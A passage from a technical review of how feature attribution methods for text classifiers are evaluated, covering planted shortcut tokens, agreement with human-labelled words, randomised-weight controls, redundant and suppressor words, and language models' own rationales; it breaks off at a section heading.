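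The two-token types imitate cues in real data. Film-review classifiers learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", where the "3" means little without the "10" and the order matters.

To create a planted text, they draw a text from the dataset, choose a class at random, insert the matching tokens at random positions and label the text with that class. A glowing review can therefore contain N and have the label "negative". These texts make the dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also insert just one of the tokens into some of the original texts without changing the labels, so that the classifier can learn to ignore a lone token.

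They then train one classifier on the mixed data and another of the same architecture on the original data, and check both on test texts that all contain the shortcut. The first classifier should get nearly all of them right, and the second should do no better than chance. Across three datasets and three shortcut types, the lowest accuracy of the first classifier was 99.7% for BERT and 99.8% for a recurrent network (an LSTM). The classifiers trained on the original data all scored 50%. Planting the shortcuts lowered average accuracy on the ordinary test texts by at most 0.6 percentage points.

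The checks work because the class of a planted text is random. A classifier that did not use the tokens would be right half the time, so one that did not use them in a fraction p of the texts would have an accuracy of about 1 − p/2. An accuracy of 99.7% therefore means the classifier did not use the tokens in at most about 0.6% of the texts.

Mixing planted and ordinary texts also prevents a classifier from using a token's absence to predict the class. If only positive texts contained a planted token, a classifier could call every text without the token negative, and no word in a negative text would be the right one to highlight. In the mixed data, most texts contain no shortcut and can belong to either class.

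The checks are weaker for the two-token shortcuts. Every text in the token-in-context test contains C, so a classifier that looked only at N and P would also score 100%. So would a classifier that responded to the first token of an ordered pair and ignored the second. The lone tokens in the training data discourage such simplifications, but the two checks can't detect them. Measuring accuracy on test texts with a lone token would reveal them.

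### Results for BERT and the recurrent network

The next table shows results for full-length film reviews. Each cell gives precision at k, where k is the number of planted tokens, followed by the mean rank in brackets. The best possible mean rank is 1 for the single-token shortcut and 2 for the others. Integrated gradients uses the mask token as its baseline for BERT and zeros for the recurrent network.

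| Network | Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 (1) | 0.87 (2) | 0.96 (2) |
| BERT | Gradient times input | 0.59 (106) | 0.35 (214) | 0.50 (189) |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 0.99 (1) | 0.64 (109) | 0.61 (83) |
| BERT | LIME, 3,000 variants | 0.99 (2) | 0.77 (97) | 0.71 (56) |
| Recurrent | Gradient, L2 norm | 1.00 (1) | 0.50 (22) | 0.52 (50) |
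| Recurrent | Gradient times input | 1.00 (1) | 0.35 (212) | 0.81 (24) |
| Recurrent | Integrated gradients | 1.00 (1) | 0.67 (118) | 0.79 (95) |
| Recurrent | LIME, 3,000 variants | 1.00 (1) | 0.66 (82) | 0.80 (40) |
| Either | Random scores | 0.00 (120) | 0.01 (161) | 0.01 (162) |

For BERT, the gradient norm had the highest precision, or came within 0.01 of it, in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. When it missed a token, that token must usually have ranked third or fourth, given a precision of 0.87 and a mean rank that rounds to 2.

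The same method did poorly on the recurrent network. Its precision was between 0.50 and 0.56 for every two-token shortcut, so it typically found one token and missed the other. Missing one was probably an error, at least in Wikipedia comments, where other methods reached 0.95 or more on the same kind of shortcut. Those scores would be hard to explain if the network had relied on only one token. The method also missed most single-token shortcuts in the comments, although gradient times input, integrated gradients and LIME all had a precision of 1.00 on them. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which carry each layer's input directly to its output, make its gradients less noisy.

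Gradient times input shows why a test with single tokens isn't enough. In the recurrent network, the method was perfect on single tokens for all three datasets, but its precision for a token in context ranged from 0.35 to 0.76. For BERT, its precision didn't exceed 0.59 on any shortcut.

The best method for the recurrent network also depended on the texts. For a token in context, integrated gradients did best on short review sentences (0.88), while LIME did best on full-length reviews (0.73) and comments (0.96), each in its best configuration. The ranking of methods also depended on the measure. On full-length reviews with a token in context, integrated gradients had a higher precision than the gradient norm but a much worse mean rank (118 against 22).

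A review's sentiment sometimes agrees with the planted class, so it may also contribute to the prediction. Bastings and colleagues repeated the test with shortcuts that always contradicted the original class and got very similar results.

### Articles as the only clue

Planting a shortcut without reassigning the classes does not establish which features a classifier uses. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) examined an earlier test that used photographs of dogs and birds whose backgrounds perfectly matched the animal. The test relied on the assumption that the classifier must use the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those images could reach high accuracy from the background alone, the animal alone or both, so nobody could know which an explanation should highlight.

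Their solution is to weaken the original clues by changing labels. If each text in a two-class dataset keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the other one, no classifier can expect an accuracy above

max(r, 1 − r)

from the original content. With r = 0.5 the limit is 50%, and any reliable accuracy above that must come from the inserted clue. The random classes of Bastings and colleagues' planted texts follow the same principle, but Zhou and colleagues apply it to the whole dataset.

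The text experiment used 12,000 beer reviews with randomly assigned classes. Every article was changed to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones, so the articles were the only words connected to the class. A recurrent network with attention correctly classified over 97% of the 1,000 test reviews, which is practically impossible by chance.

The attention weights, used as word scores, did not reveal how the classifier made its predictions. The articles received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than random scores would have given them, since they made up 7.9% of the words. Their average share of the attention over 11 training runs was 10.3%.

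The network must have used the articles despite their low share, since it could not have reached 97% without them. Attention weights can reflect neighbouring words, so the weight on "beer" may come from the "the" in front of it. The experiment is therefore evidence against treating attention weights as word scores, even though the weights are part of the network's calculation.

In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review depended on the class. The articles in the other half were also all changed to a single word, but that word was chosen at random. When the informative articles were in the first half, one network put almost all its attention on them. But over 11 training runs, they received only 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0%, while the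 useless articles in the first half received 12.6%. All these networks had accuracies above 97%, so a single training run can be very misleading about attention, even when the network is accurate.

Zhou and colleagues also tested models that first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone. On the simple version, nearly all came close to the best possible precision and recall for the number of words they selected. On the harder version, they still selected almost only articles, but often included useless ones, especially when they had learned to select words by reinforcement learning. The classifying part saw these useless articles but could not have benefited from them.

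The repeated clue makes recall hard to interpret in these experiments. One informative article is enough to reveal the class, so a classifier may use only the first one. An explanation that highlights only that article would then be right and have perfect precision, but its recall would be low.

### Sentences that differ only in gender

*GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) uses natural words instead of artificial tokens. Its dataset, GECO, starts from 1,610 sentences in Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular classic books. Each sentence has a female, a male and a non-binary version, and the classifier's task is to identify the version.

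These sentences come in two sets, each with 4,830 versions. In the first, only the words that refer to the grammatical subject change. "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Aunt" and "They touch the heart of their Aunt". In the second, all gendered words change, so the aunt becomes an uncle or a "Parent's Sibling". In both sets, the changed words are the labelled ones. The first set is harder because a classifier has to distinguish gendered words that refer to the subject from those that don't, such as "Aunt".

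Wilming and colleagues adapted BERT to the task in several ways, varying which parts of the network they trained. They compared these versions with an unadapted BERT and with a small network with one attention layer, trained from scratch.

| Parts changed in training | Learning rate | Accuracy, all gendered words | Accuracy, subject words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 65.2% | 56.6% |
| Classification layer | 0.01 | 98.7% | 90.2% |
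| Classification layer, new embeddings | 0.0001 | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Classification layer, existing embeddings | 0.01 | 99.8% | 97.4% |
| Classification layer, existing embeddings and attention | 0.000005 | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Small network from scratch | 0.01 | 99.5% | 85.1% |

They scored eight attribution methods by the share of attribution mass on the labelled words. Most methods stayed below 0.25 on the subject-only set but often exceeded it on the other set, which has more labelled words. Integrated gradients did best for the BERT models on both sets and always beat random scores.

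The same methods scored differently depending on which layers had been trained. On the set with all gendered words, they scored higher for the two versions of BERT in which training changed the embeddings but not the attention layers. They scored lower when training changed only the classification layer or changed everything. For the small network, almost all methods did much better relative to random scores.

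Wilming and colleagues conclude that BERT's embeddings contain gender bias from its original training, and that this bias distorts the explanations. They may be right, but the versions they compare also differ in learning rate. The version with all weights trained had a learning rate 2,000 times smaller than the version with only the existing embeddings and the classification layer trained, so its embeddings may hardly have changed. A simpler explanation for the high scores is that, with the attention layers frozen, the network has to store much of what it learns in the embeddings of the gendered words, which could draw attributions to those words whether or not BERT was biased.

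The labels also seem to miss some informative words. A sample record in the paper labels "Paul" and "his" in "Paul loves his dog", but not "loves". In the non-binary version the verb becomes "love", so its ending helps distinguish that version from the other two. An attribution method that highlights the verb therefore gets a lower score, even though the verb is informative.

### Reliance and information about the class

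In GECO, Wilming and colleagues count a word as important if it is statistically associated with the class in the data, regardless of the classifier. A planted shortcut has such an association too, but the accuracy checks also show that the trained classifier relies on it.

The highest scores in GECOBench belong to a baseline that measures how each word varies with the class across the dataset, without using the classifier. Among the attribution methods, only gradient times input on the small network came close. A method can therefore get an excellent score on GECO without using any information about the network it is supposed to explain.

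Suppose a biased classifier reads "She prepares dinner in the kitchen" and relies partly on "kitchen" to call the sentence female. An attribution method that highlights "kitchen" describes this classifier correctly but loses marks, because the word occurs equally often in all three versions. Wilming and colleagues themselves note that developers can't tell whether an attribution that suggests a flaw in the model reflects real bias or some other artefact of the data. (Classifiers can also make legitimate use of words that have no association with the class on their own.)

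GECO could provide evidence of reliance if explanations were scored only on sentences that the classifier gets right in all three versions. Only the changed words differ between versions, so they must have caused the predictions to differ. This would tie the labels much more closely to the classifier. On the set with all gendered words, an accuracy of 99.8% means that at most 0.6% of the sentences would be excluded. On the subject-only set, up to 29% could be excluded for the BERT with an accuracy of 90.2%.

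Even then, the other words could have some influence. "Kitchen" might push all three versions towards "female" without changing any prediction. Planted shortcuts have the same limitation, since the sentiment of a review can still affect the classifier's confidence. A good method should therefore rank the decisive words first, but it need not give all other words a score of zero. Precision at the top of the ranking suits these designs better than the share of attribution mass.

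### From artificial tokens to ordinary words

Artificial tokens are unusually easy clues. They have no other meaning, they never mislead, and they appear in a large share of the classifier's training texts. A method could find them every time and still miss the subtler clues in real data.

In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) directly compare the two kinds of clue, using BERT and the gradient norm for both. They kept the five highest-scoring tokens of each text and clustered texts with similar top tokens. When they planted a two-token shortcut in some short film-review sentences, one cluster contained all 227 of those sentences and no others.

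They then looked for numerical ratings in 2,500 full-length reviews that BERT had classified as negative. A search for patterns such as "4 / 10" found 245 reviews with a rating. One cluster again consisted almost entirely of these reviews (precision 0.98), but it contained only half of them (recall 0.50). Most of the missing reviews had at most one digit among their top five tokens.

The lower recall could mean that the gradient norm missed ratings that decided the class. It could also mean that BERT relied on words like "awful" in those reviews and didn't need the rating. Ebert and colleagues take the result as a sign that real patterns are subtler and don't determine the class. Deleting the ratings and checking whether the predictions change would help separate the two explanations.

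In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) criticise earlier tests for using only extreme shortcuts, and plant ordinary actors' names instead. They trained GPT-2, an older language model, to classify film reviews, using data in which one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. They then put each name into test reviews of the opposite class and measured how much accuracy fell.

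| Reviews | Original name | "Good" actor | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

The average drop with the misleading name is ((84.1 − 54.3) + (69.9 − 33.4)) / 2 = 33 percentage points, although only 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name. With names in 1% of the reviews, the classifier misclassified every review with a misleading name. Accuracy still fell by 4 points even when each name appeared in 0.1% of the reviews and only 80% of those reviews belonged to the name's usual class.

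This design is more realistic, but without accuracy near 100%, researchers can't be as certain that the planted name decided the class. When names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, the classifier still correctly classified more than half of the positive reviews that contained the "bad" actor. The name didn't decide the class in those reviews, though it may have lowered the classifier's confidence, so it would be wrong to label the name as the decisive word in every text. Researchers could instead measure the effect of swapping the name in each review and check whether the attribution scores rise and fall with that effect.

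Eshuijs and colleagues instead inserted either the "bad" actor or a random name into 1,000 positive reviews and measured how well an attribution method's scores separated the two kinds of name. LIME did better than integrated gradients. Their own method, which traces the decision back through the attention heads that push most strongly towards a class, separated the names about as well as LIME, with a wider gap between the two kinds' scores. Switching off those heads cut the average drop in accuracy from 30 points to 6, independent evidence that they are responsible for much of the shortcut's effect.

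This test doesn't compare the planted name's score with the scores of the other words in the review. A method could score the planted name higher than any random name and still rank it below twenty other words, where a developer would be unlikely to notice it.

### Larger language models

A large language model can learn a task from solved examples in its prompt, without further training. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) plant one decisive example among the others in the prompt. In one task, "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", so the rule could be to add two letters or to double the number of letters. One further example, in which "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. An attribution method should give this example one of the two highest scores, because the model needs it and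 one of the others to identify the rule.

Ye and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters from the Llama-2, Gemma-2 and Mistral families. A correct answer to a single question is weak evidence that a model relied on the decisive example, because a model choosing between the two rules at random would be right half the time. To make sure the models could use the example, the researchers fine-tuned them on each task and scored explanations only for correct answers.

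Deleting each example in turn and measuring the effect generally worked best. Ye and colleagues consider this somewhat obvious, because they designed the tasks to be unsolvable without the decisive example. Among the other methods, the gradient norm often beat integrated gradients and attention weights, as it did for BERT. But no method worked reliably across tasks and models, and some often failed even when the model only had to look up a value stated in the prompt. Gradient-based methods generally did worse on larger models, while asking the model to name the most informative example worked better.

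In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) plant whole sentences in long texts. Each sentence links a key to a value, and the model has to report the values for certain keys. Their method, also called DeltaTrace, runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy with the context masked, then divides the difference in the log-probability of the response among the tokens. The table shows the percentage of the relevant sentences' tokens that each method ranked in its top 10% for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. FlashTrace is an earlier method for long responses, AttnLRP adapts LRP to attention layers, and the last column shows results for a perturbation method.

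| Task | DeltaTrace | FlashTrace | AttnLRP | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 keys | 67 | 46 | 21 | 39 |
| 4 keys | 47 | 40 | 20 | 9 |
| 8 keys | 14 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 values of one key | 78 | 53 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 values of one key | 57 | 49 | 24 | 16 |
| 8 values of one key | 25 | 20 | 16 | 8 |

DeltaTrace has the highest recall in every row, and it also beat FlashTrace on all six tasks with the newer Qwen3.5-9B. But marking a random 10% of the tokens would give an average recall of 10%, so with eight keys DeltaTrace is only slightly better than chance, and the other three methods are worse.

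Part of the decline from two keys to eight may come from the fixed limit of 10%. If the relevant sentences made up a fifth of the text, even a perfect ranking could reach only 50% recall. The measure also counts every token of a planted sentence, although the model may need little more than the key and the value. A method that highlighted only those two would lose recall for omitting the words between them.

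The methods ranked slightly differently on HotpotQA, a set of questions for which people had labelled the supporting facts. AttnLRP included all the supporting facts for 42 of the 48 questions (87.5%) and DeltaTrace for 41 (85.4%), a difference of only one question.

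## What agreement with labels shows about the classifier

Developers who compare the words an attribution method marks with labelled words usually want to know whether the method finds the words a classifier relies on. A high kappa is evidence that it does only if the classifier relies on the labelled words and no others. The accuracy checks give good reason to believe this for planted shortcuts, but for labels from people or from an algorithm such as IDC's, it is an assumption that needs a separate test.

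Without the assumption, a method can get the same kappa whether it identifies the words the classifier used or misses them. In the invented review that begins "The acting is wooden", the labelled words are "wooden", "stale", "dull" and "tedious", the method marks "tedious", "stale", "sequel", "wooden" and "hour", and kappa is 0.57. If the classifier relied on exactly the five marked words, the method made no mistakes, and the labels are wrong on three words, since the classifier used "sequel" and "hour" and ignored "dull". If the classifier relied only on "dull", the labels are again wrong on three words, but all five marks are wrong too, and the method missed the only word that mattered.

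In general, let M, L and R be the sets of marked words, labelled words and words the classifier relies on, and let d(A, B) be the number of words that belong to just one of the sets A and B. Then

|d(M, L) − d(L, R)| ≤ d(M, R) ≤ d(M, L) + d(L, R)

Agreement scores depend on d(M, L), but the developer cares about d(M, R), the number of errors the method makes about the classifier. In the example, d(M, L) and d(L, R) are both 3, so d(M, R) can range from 0 to 6.

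### Explaining a low score

A low score can come from a poor attribution method, a classifier that uses other words, incomplete labels or a badly chosen cut.

When agreement is low, the easiest possible cause to check is the cutoff for marking words. Marking as many words as are labelled, or computing average precision, which needs no cutoff, shows whether the explanation ranked the words well despite the low agreement.

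Researchers can check for incomplete labels by showing new annotators the words counted as false positives and asking whether each one supports the class. They can mix in random unmarked words to see how readily the annotators say yes to any word.

If the classifier uses words outside the labels, changing those words should change its output. One could test this by replacing "sequel" with "film" in several hundred reviews. If confidence in "negative" consistently falls, the explanation method was right to mark "sequel". If confidence does not change, but replacing the unmarked word "dull" has a large effect, the method is probably at fault. Planting a shortcut in the same kind of network is another way to test the method.

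*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* applied the same explanation methods to BERT, a convolutional network and a recurrent network, and found that agreement with human labels was always highest for BERT. Accuracy doesn't fully explain such differences. On e-SNLI's sentence pairs, the recurrent network classified better than the convolutional one (F1 of 0.793 against 0.768), but its explanations agreed less with the human labels. It may have relied on less human-like cues, or the methods may have explained it less well.

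### Do classifiers rely on the words people label?

Running the classifier on the text without its labelled words, and again on those words alone, tests the assumption more directly.

| Without the labelled words, the prediction | From the labelled words alone, the prediction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| changes | stays | The classifier relies mainly on the labelled words |
| stays | stays | The labelled words are enough, but so are others |
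| changes | changes | The labelled words matter only together with others |
| stays | changes | The classifier relies on other words |

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, ran both tests on six datasets with four kinds of classifier. The most accurate was RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Deleting the human rationale lowered its confidence by 0.3 to 0.5 on average, depending on the dataset. The drop was far smaller for logistic regression and random forests, which are much simpler classifiers. But in five of the six datasets, the rationale alone preserved their confidence better than RoBERTa's. The assumption therefore holds to different degrees for different classifiers, even with the same texts and labels.

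Some of the failures came from the labels. One annotator's rationale for a claim about an album's release date left out the album's title, and the words it did include gave the classifier almost no support for its answer. In an abusive comment on Wikipedia, an annotator selected only one of two insults. Deleting that insult lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.001, because the other insult was enough to support its answer.

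### High scores that don't depend on the classifier

A program that highlights every word on a fixed list of sentiment words could mark exactly the four labelled words in the invented review and get a kappa of 1. It would mark the same words even if the classifier based its decision on the review's length or an actor's name.

A word list can match word labels without explaining the network. Explainers trained on word labels can also score well this way, and the baseline that scored best on GECO's gendered sentences did not use the classifier.

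Baselines that ignore the classifier show how high an explanation can score without using it. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) uses four such baselines for images, including two edge detectors, and reports that edge detectors had beaten some attribution methods in earlier work. A natural equivalent for film reviews would be a published list of sentiment words.

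### Rescoring with random weights

A stronger control is to destroy what the classifier has learned and score the method again:

1. Compute kappa for the trained classifier.
2. Replace the classifier's weights with random numbers, and compute the attributions again with the same settings and the same cut.
3. Score them against the same labels, repeat with several sets of random weights, and subtract the average kappa from the original one.

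A classifier with random weights has learned nothing about film reviews, so any agreement between its explanations and people's labels must come from the explanation method or the texts. The list of sentiment words has the same kappa with trained and random weights. Suppose method A has a kappa of 0.45 with the trained classifier and 0.38 with random weights, while method B has 0.35 and 0.03. Method A agrees better with people, but only 0.07 of its kappa depends on what the classifier learned. For method B, that figure is 0.32, so its score is better evidence about the classifier.

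The idea comes from image classification. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts how Adebayo and colleagues tested explanation methods in 2018 on networks with randomised weights and on networks trained with randomly assigned classes. Only two of the methods fully passed both tests. The others produced very similar highlights whether or not the network had learned anything.

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* applied the control to word labels, comparing five trained networks of each kind with five randomly initialised ones. When gradient-based scores were averaged over the embedding's components, those from trained networks agreed with human labels about as much as those from random networks, or less, so such scores provide practically no evidence about what a network has learned.

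Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, compared two classifiers' highlights directly. They took the top 25% of tokens from each and divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either set. The table shows results averaged over four datasets and four pretrained networks. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

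| Method | Overlap between two trained classifiers | Overlap between a trained and a randomised classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

Two random rankings would overlap by about 0.25/1.75 = 14%. SHAP's highlights were the only ones that changed much more after randomisation than between two trained classifiers. However, Zafar and colleagues randomised only the layers above the pretrained network. Most of each classifier stayed the same, so their results don't prove that the gradient method ignores the classifier.

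Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found a much greater change. They randomised a BERT sentiment classifier layer by layer from the top, and the typical similarity between the old and new integrated-gradients scores fell to about zero once the top layer was random. The difference probably comes from how the two teams reduced each token's vector of scores to one number. Kokhlikyan and colleagues summed the signed components, while Zafar and colleagues used the L2 norm. Randomising the top layer can reverse which words count for or against a class. This changes the signed scores completely but may leave their sizes in much the same order. Researchers who use this control should therefore reduce the vectors the same way as in the main test and randomise every layer.

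Passing the control is necessary but not sufficient, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out for randomisation checks in general. Training might make a network more sensitive to all sentiment words, even though an actor's name decides its prediction for a particular review. Agreement with human labels would then rise with training, but the highlights for that review would still be wrong. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can also fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights, such as how researchers processed signed scores.

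### Redundant words

A good method can get a recall of zero even if the labels describe the classifier perfectly. Take a classifier that answers "negative" if a review contains "dull", "stale" or "tedious", and "positive" otherwise. A review contains all three words, and all three are labelled. Let f be 1 for "negative" and 0 for "positive". Leave-one-out gives

score of "dull" = f(x) − f(x without "dull") = 1 − 1 = 0

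and the same for "stale" and "tedious". If a word needs a positive score to be marked, the method marks nothing, and both recall and kappa are 0. In a review with only one of the three words, that word scores 1 and recall is perfect. The more evidence the classifier has for its answer, the worse leave-one-out looks.

Methods that remove several words at once avoid this. A Shapley value is a word's average effect when the words join the text in random order. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, write it as

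φᵢ = (1/M!) · Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where M is the number of words, the sum runs over all M! orders, S is the set of words that come before word i, and v is the output for a set of words. "Dull" changes the output only if it comes before both "stale" and "tedious", which happens in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3.

If LIME's random variants keep each word half the time and all count equally, LIME gives "dull", "stale" and "tedious" a weight of 1/4 each. Every variant with "dull" is classified as negative, and so are three quarters of those without it, because "stale" or "tedious" usually remains. The weight of "dull" is the difference between these two proportions, and the same calculation applies to the other two words.

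For the gradient methods, the classifier needs a smooth version, such as

f = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)

where a, b and c go from 0 to 1 as the three words fade in. With all three fully present, the gradient is zero. Integrated gradients gives each word ∫₀¹ (1 − α)² dα = 1/3.

Whether leave-one-out made a mistake depends on what "important" means. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes explanations that select a set of features sufficient to preserve or change an output from attributions that measure each feature's contribution. Applied to the three words, different definitions call for different labels:

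| Definition of an important word | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| It contributes to the prediction | All three words |
| It belongs to a smallest set that preserves the prediction | Any one of the three |
| Deleting it alone changes the prediction | None |

Leave-one-out gives the correct answer under the last definition. People who label all the evidence use something like the contribution definition, while people who stop once they have labeled enough words to justify the class produce a sufficient set. A method can lose recall simply because its scores and the labels rest on different definitions.

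Researchers can allow for redundancy by grouping interchangeable words and checking whether the method finds at least one word in each group. They can identify these groups by deleting combinations of words, though the number of combinations grows quickly. Carton and colleagues tested for redundancy by removing random parts of human rationales and tracking the classifier's confidence. They found more redundancy in rationales for film reviews and abusive comments than in those for questions and factual claims. Redundancy is therefore likely to be the biggest problem in sentiment classification, one of the most common tasks for testing attribution methods.

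### Suppressor words

A classifier may also need a word that has no connection with the class. Suppose half of all reviews come from a website that ends every review with "Have a great day". Positive reviews contain one genuine "great", and negative reviews contain none. Let s be the number of genuine uses and d be 1 if the closing line is present. The counts of the two words are then

x₁ (count of "great") = s + d

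x₂ (count of "day") = d

and the classifier can recover the class from f = x₁ − x₂ = s.

| Review | "great" | "day" | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, no closing line | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Positive, closing line | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative, no closing line | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative, closing line | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the four kinds of review are equally common, "day" is as frequent in positive reviews as in negative ones. But a classifier that counted only "great" could reach at most 75% accuracy, because a review with a count of 1 could be positive or negative. Statisticians call a variable like "day" a suppressor because it carries no information about the class by itself but removes irrelevant variation from a variable that does.

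Most attribution methods give credit to suppressors. Deleting "day" from a negative review with the closing line raises f from 0 to 1 and flips the prediction, so leave-one-out counts the word as strong evidence for "negative". In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) prove that both gradients and deletion tests credit the suppressor in a similar two-feature problem. A deletion test therefore can't be used to decide whether a suppressor should get credit. One method gives the suppressor no credit by using the covariance between each feature and the output, which is 0.25 for "great" and 0 for "day" in the example.

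Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that assigning importance to suppressors makes attributions unfit for most of their intended uses. A reader who sees "day" highlighted may conclude that the classifier uses the word as evidence of criticism. The risk is more serious in hiring, where a model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex might be discriminating, or might be using the attribute to remove the influence of sex from another feature. The score alone doesn't show which. Haufe and colleagues therefore require any feature marked as important to be statistically associated with the class.

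Chen and colleagues compare two kinds of Shapley value. Interventional values fill in unknown features independently of the known ones, while observational values use the correlations in the data. They argue that the right choice depends on whether an explanation should be true to the model or true to the data. In a model of loan defaults, applicants who changed the features with the highest interventional values lowered their predicted risk much more than those who followed the observational values. In a simulated search for the 40 genes out of 1,000 that determined the response to a drug, observational values found more of the right genes. Chen and colleagues think most explanations of AI systems should be true to the model.

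"True to the Model or True to the Data?" discusses correlated features in general, but its argument extends to suppressors. The classifier's output depends on "day", so an explanation of the classifier should include it. An explanation that is true to the data, in the paper's sense, would also include "day". For the negative review with the closing line, the interventional values are 0 for "great" and −0.5 for "day", and the observational values are −0.25 for both words.

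*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) proposes a compromise called PatternLocal. The method starts with a simple local model, such as LIME's, and then measures how each feature varies with that model's output in nearby training data. A suppressor gets a score near zero if the output no longer varies with it. The method uses the model's output rather than the true class because scores based on the true class would explain the task instead of the model.

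The two sides partly answer different questions. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, and that a developer who wants to discard unused features needs this. If the question is which words a classifier relies on, "day" should be labelled, and scoring against labels that omit it penalises a correct method. Clark and colleagues found that precision fell on images whose correlated backgrounds created suppressors, but part of the fall may have come from methods correctly reporting what the network used. "Day" is a false positive only if the question is which words are evidence of a bad review. A useful compromise would be to report how often each marked word occurs in each class next to the word.

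### Language models' own rationales

Brandl and Eberle compared agreement with labels and deletion tests for language models' explanations of their own classifications. They prompted four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (Gemma3, Llama3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral) to classify texts and then select the words or passages that supported the answer. The texts were film-review sentences in English, Danish and Italian, news articles that might contain signs of forced labour, and climate claims with evidence from Wikipedia. The kappas measure agreement between each model's own rationale and the human one, text by text, for correct classifications only.

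| Task | Classification (macro F1) | Kappa with human rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.84–1.00 | about 0.3–0.6 |
| Forced labour: excessive overtime | 0.60–0.79 | 0.21–0.48 |
| Forced labour: physical and sexual violence | 0.65–0.76 | 0.27–0.41 |
| Forced labour: abusive conditions | 0.37–0.60 | 0.19–0.27 |
| Forced labour: abuse of vulnerability | 0.25–0.57 | 0.12–0.17 |
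| Climate claims | 0.24–0.45 | 0.12–0.24 |

Agreement was highest where a few obvious words are enough to decide the label, such as "hours" for overtime or "funny" for a film. It was lowest for abuse of vulnerability, where people and models often selected general words such as "workers" and "labour". It was also low for climate claims, where the human annotators agreed poorly with one another. Gemma3 had the highest overall agreement with people, although its forced-labour classifications were the least accurate on average. Kappa was calculated only on articles the model had classified correctly, so Gemma3's kappas may come from easier articles.

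These kappas don't measure whether a model relied on the words it selected. A language model has learned from human writing and could produce a sensible list of reasons regardless of how it reached its answer. Brandl and Eberle also warn that the models had probably seen the English film reviews in training.

They therefore ran deletion tests on the film reviews and the forced-labour articles. They left out the climate claims because there is no clear way to apply gradient methods to a collection of separate statements. They masked tokens step by step and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell relative to the alternative. The models' own rationales were at least as faithful as the human ones overall, especially over the first 10% of masked tokens. The two attribution methods, gradient times input and a version of LRP for language models, were worse at finding the first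 few important tokens, though LRP consistently did better than gradient times input.

The test compares human and model rationales reasonably fairly, but it favors rationales over attributions. A rationale is an unordered set of words, so Brandl and Eberle ordered it by repeatedly choosing the tokens whose masking had the largest effect. If a rationale contains one decisive word and nine mistakes, this procedure puts the decisive word first, which hides the mistakes. The attribution methods ranked tokens without using the test results. When Brandl and Eberle masked the models' rationales in random order, the effect was much less pronounced. Researchers could make the comparison fairer by taking an equally large set of each attribution method's top tokens and ordering it by the same procedure.

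The attributions often fell on formatting, such as the marker that opens a prompt, and on publishing details, such as the names of news agencies. In the forced-labour articles, formatting tokens made up 6 to 33% of the 5% of tokens that LRP ranked most influential, depending on the model, compared with 2 to 3% of the human rationales. Scored against human labels, all these attributions would be false positives. However, the model needs an opening marker to process the prompt at all. Because the marker opens every prompt, it affects the output without helping to distinguish the classes, like a suppressor. Scoring only the tokens of the text being classified would exclude the marker but not the names of news agencies, which a classifier could be using as a spurious cue.

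Self-explanations aren't reliable in general, at least in older models. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked models from the Llama2, Falcon and Mistral families to list the words they needed to classify a text. They then replaced those words with "[REDACTED]" and asked the models to classify the text in a new session, with "unknown" as a possible answer. Whether the models could still classify the text depended on the model and the task. The largest Llama2 model, for example, listed the necessary words in two of four tasks, but not in sentiment classification.

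### What deletion tests can settle

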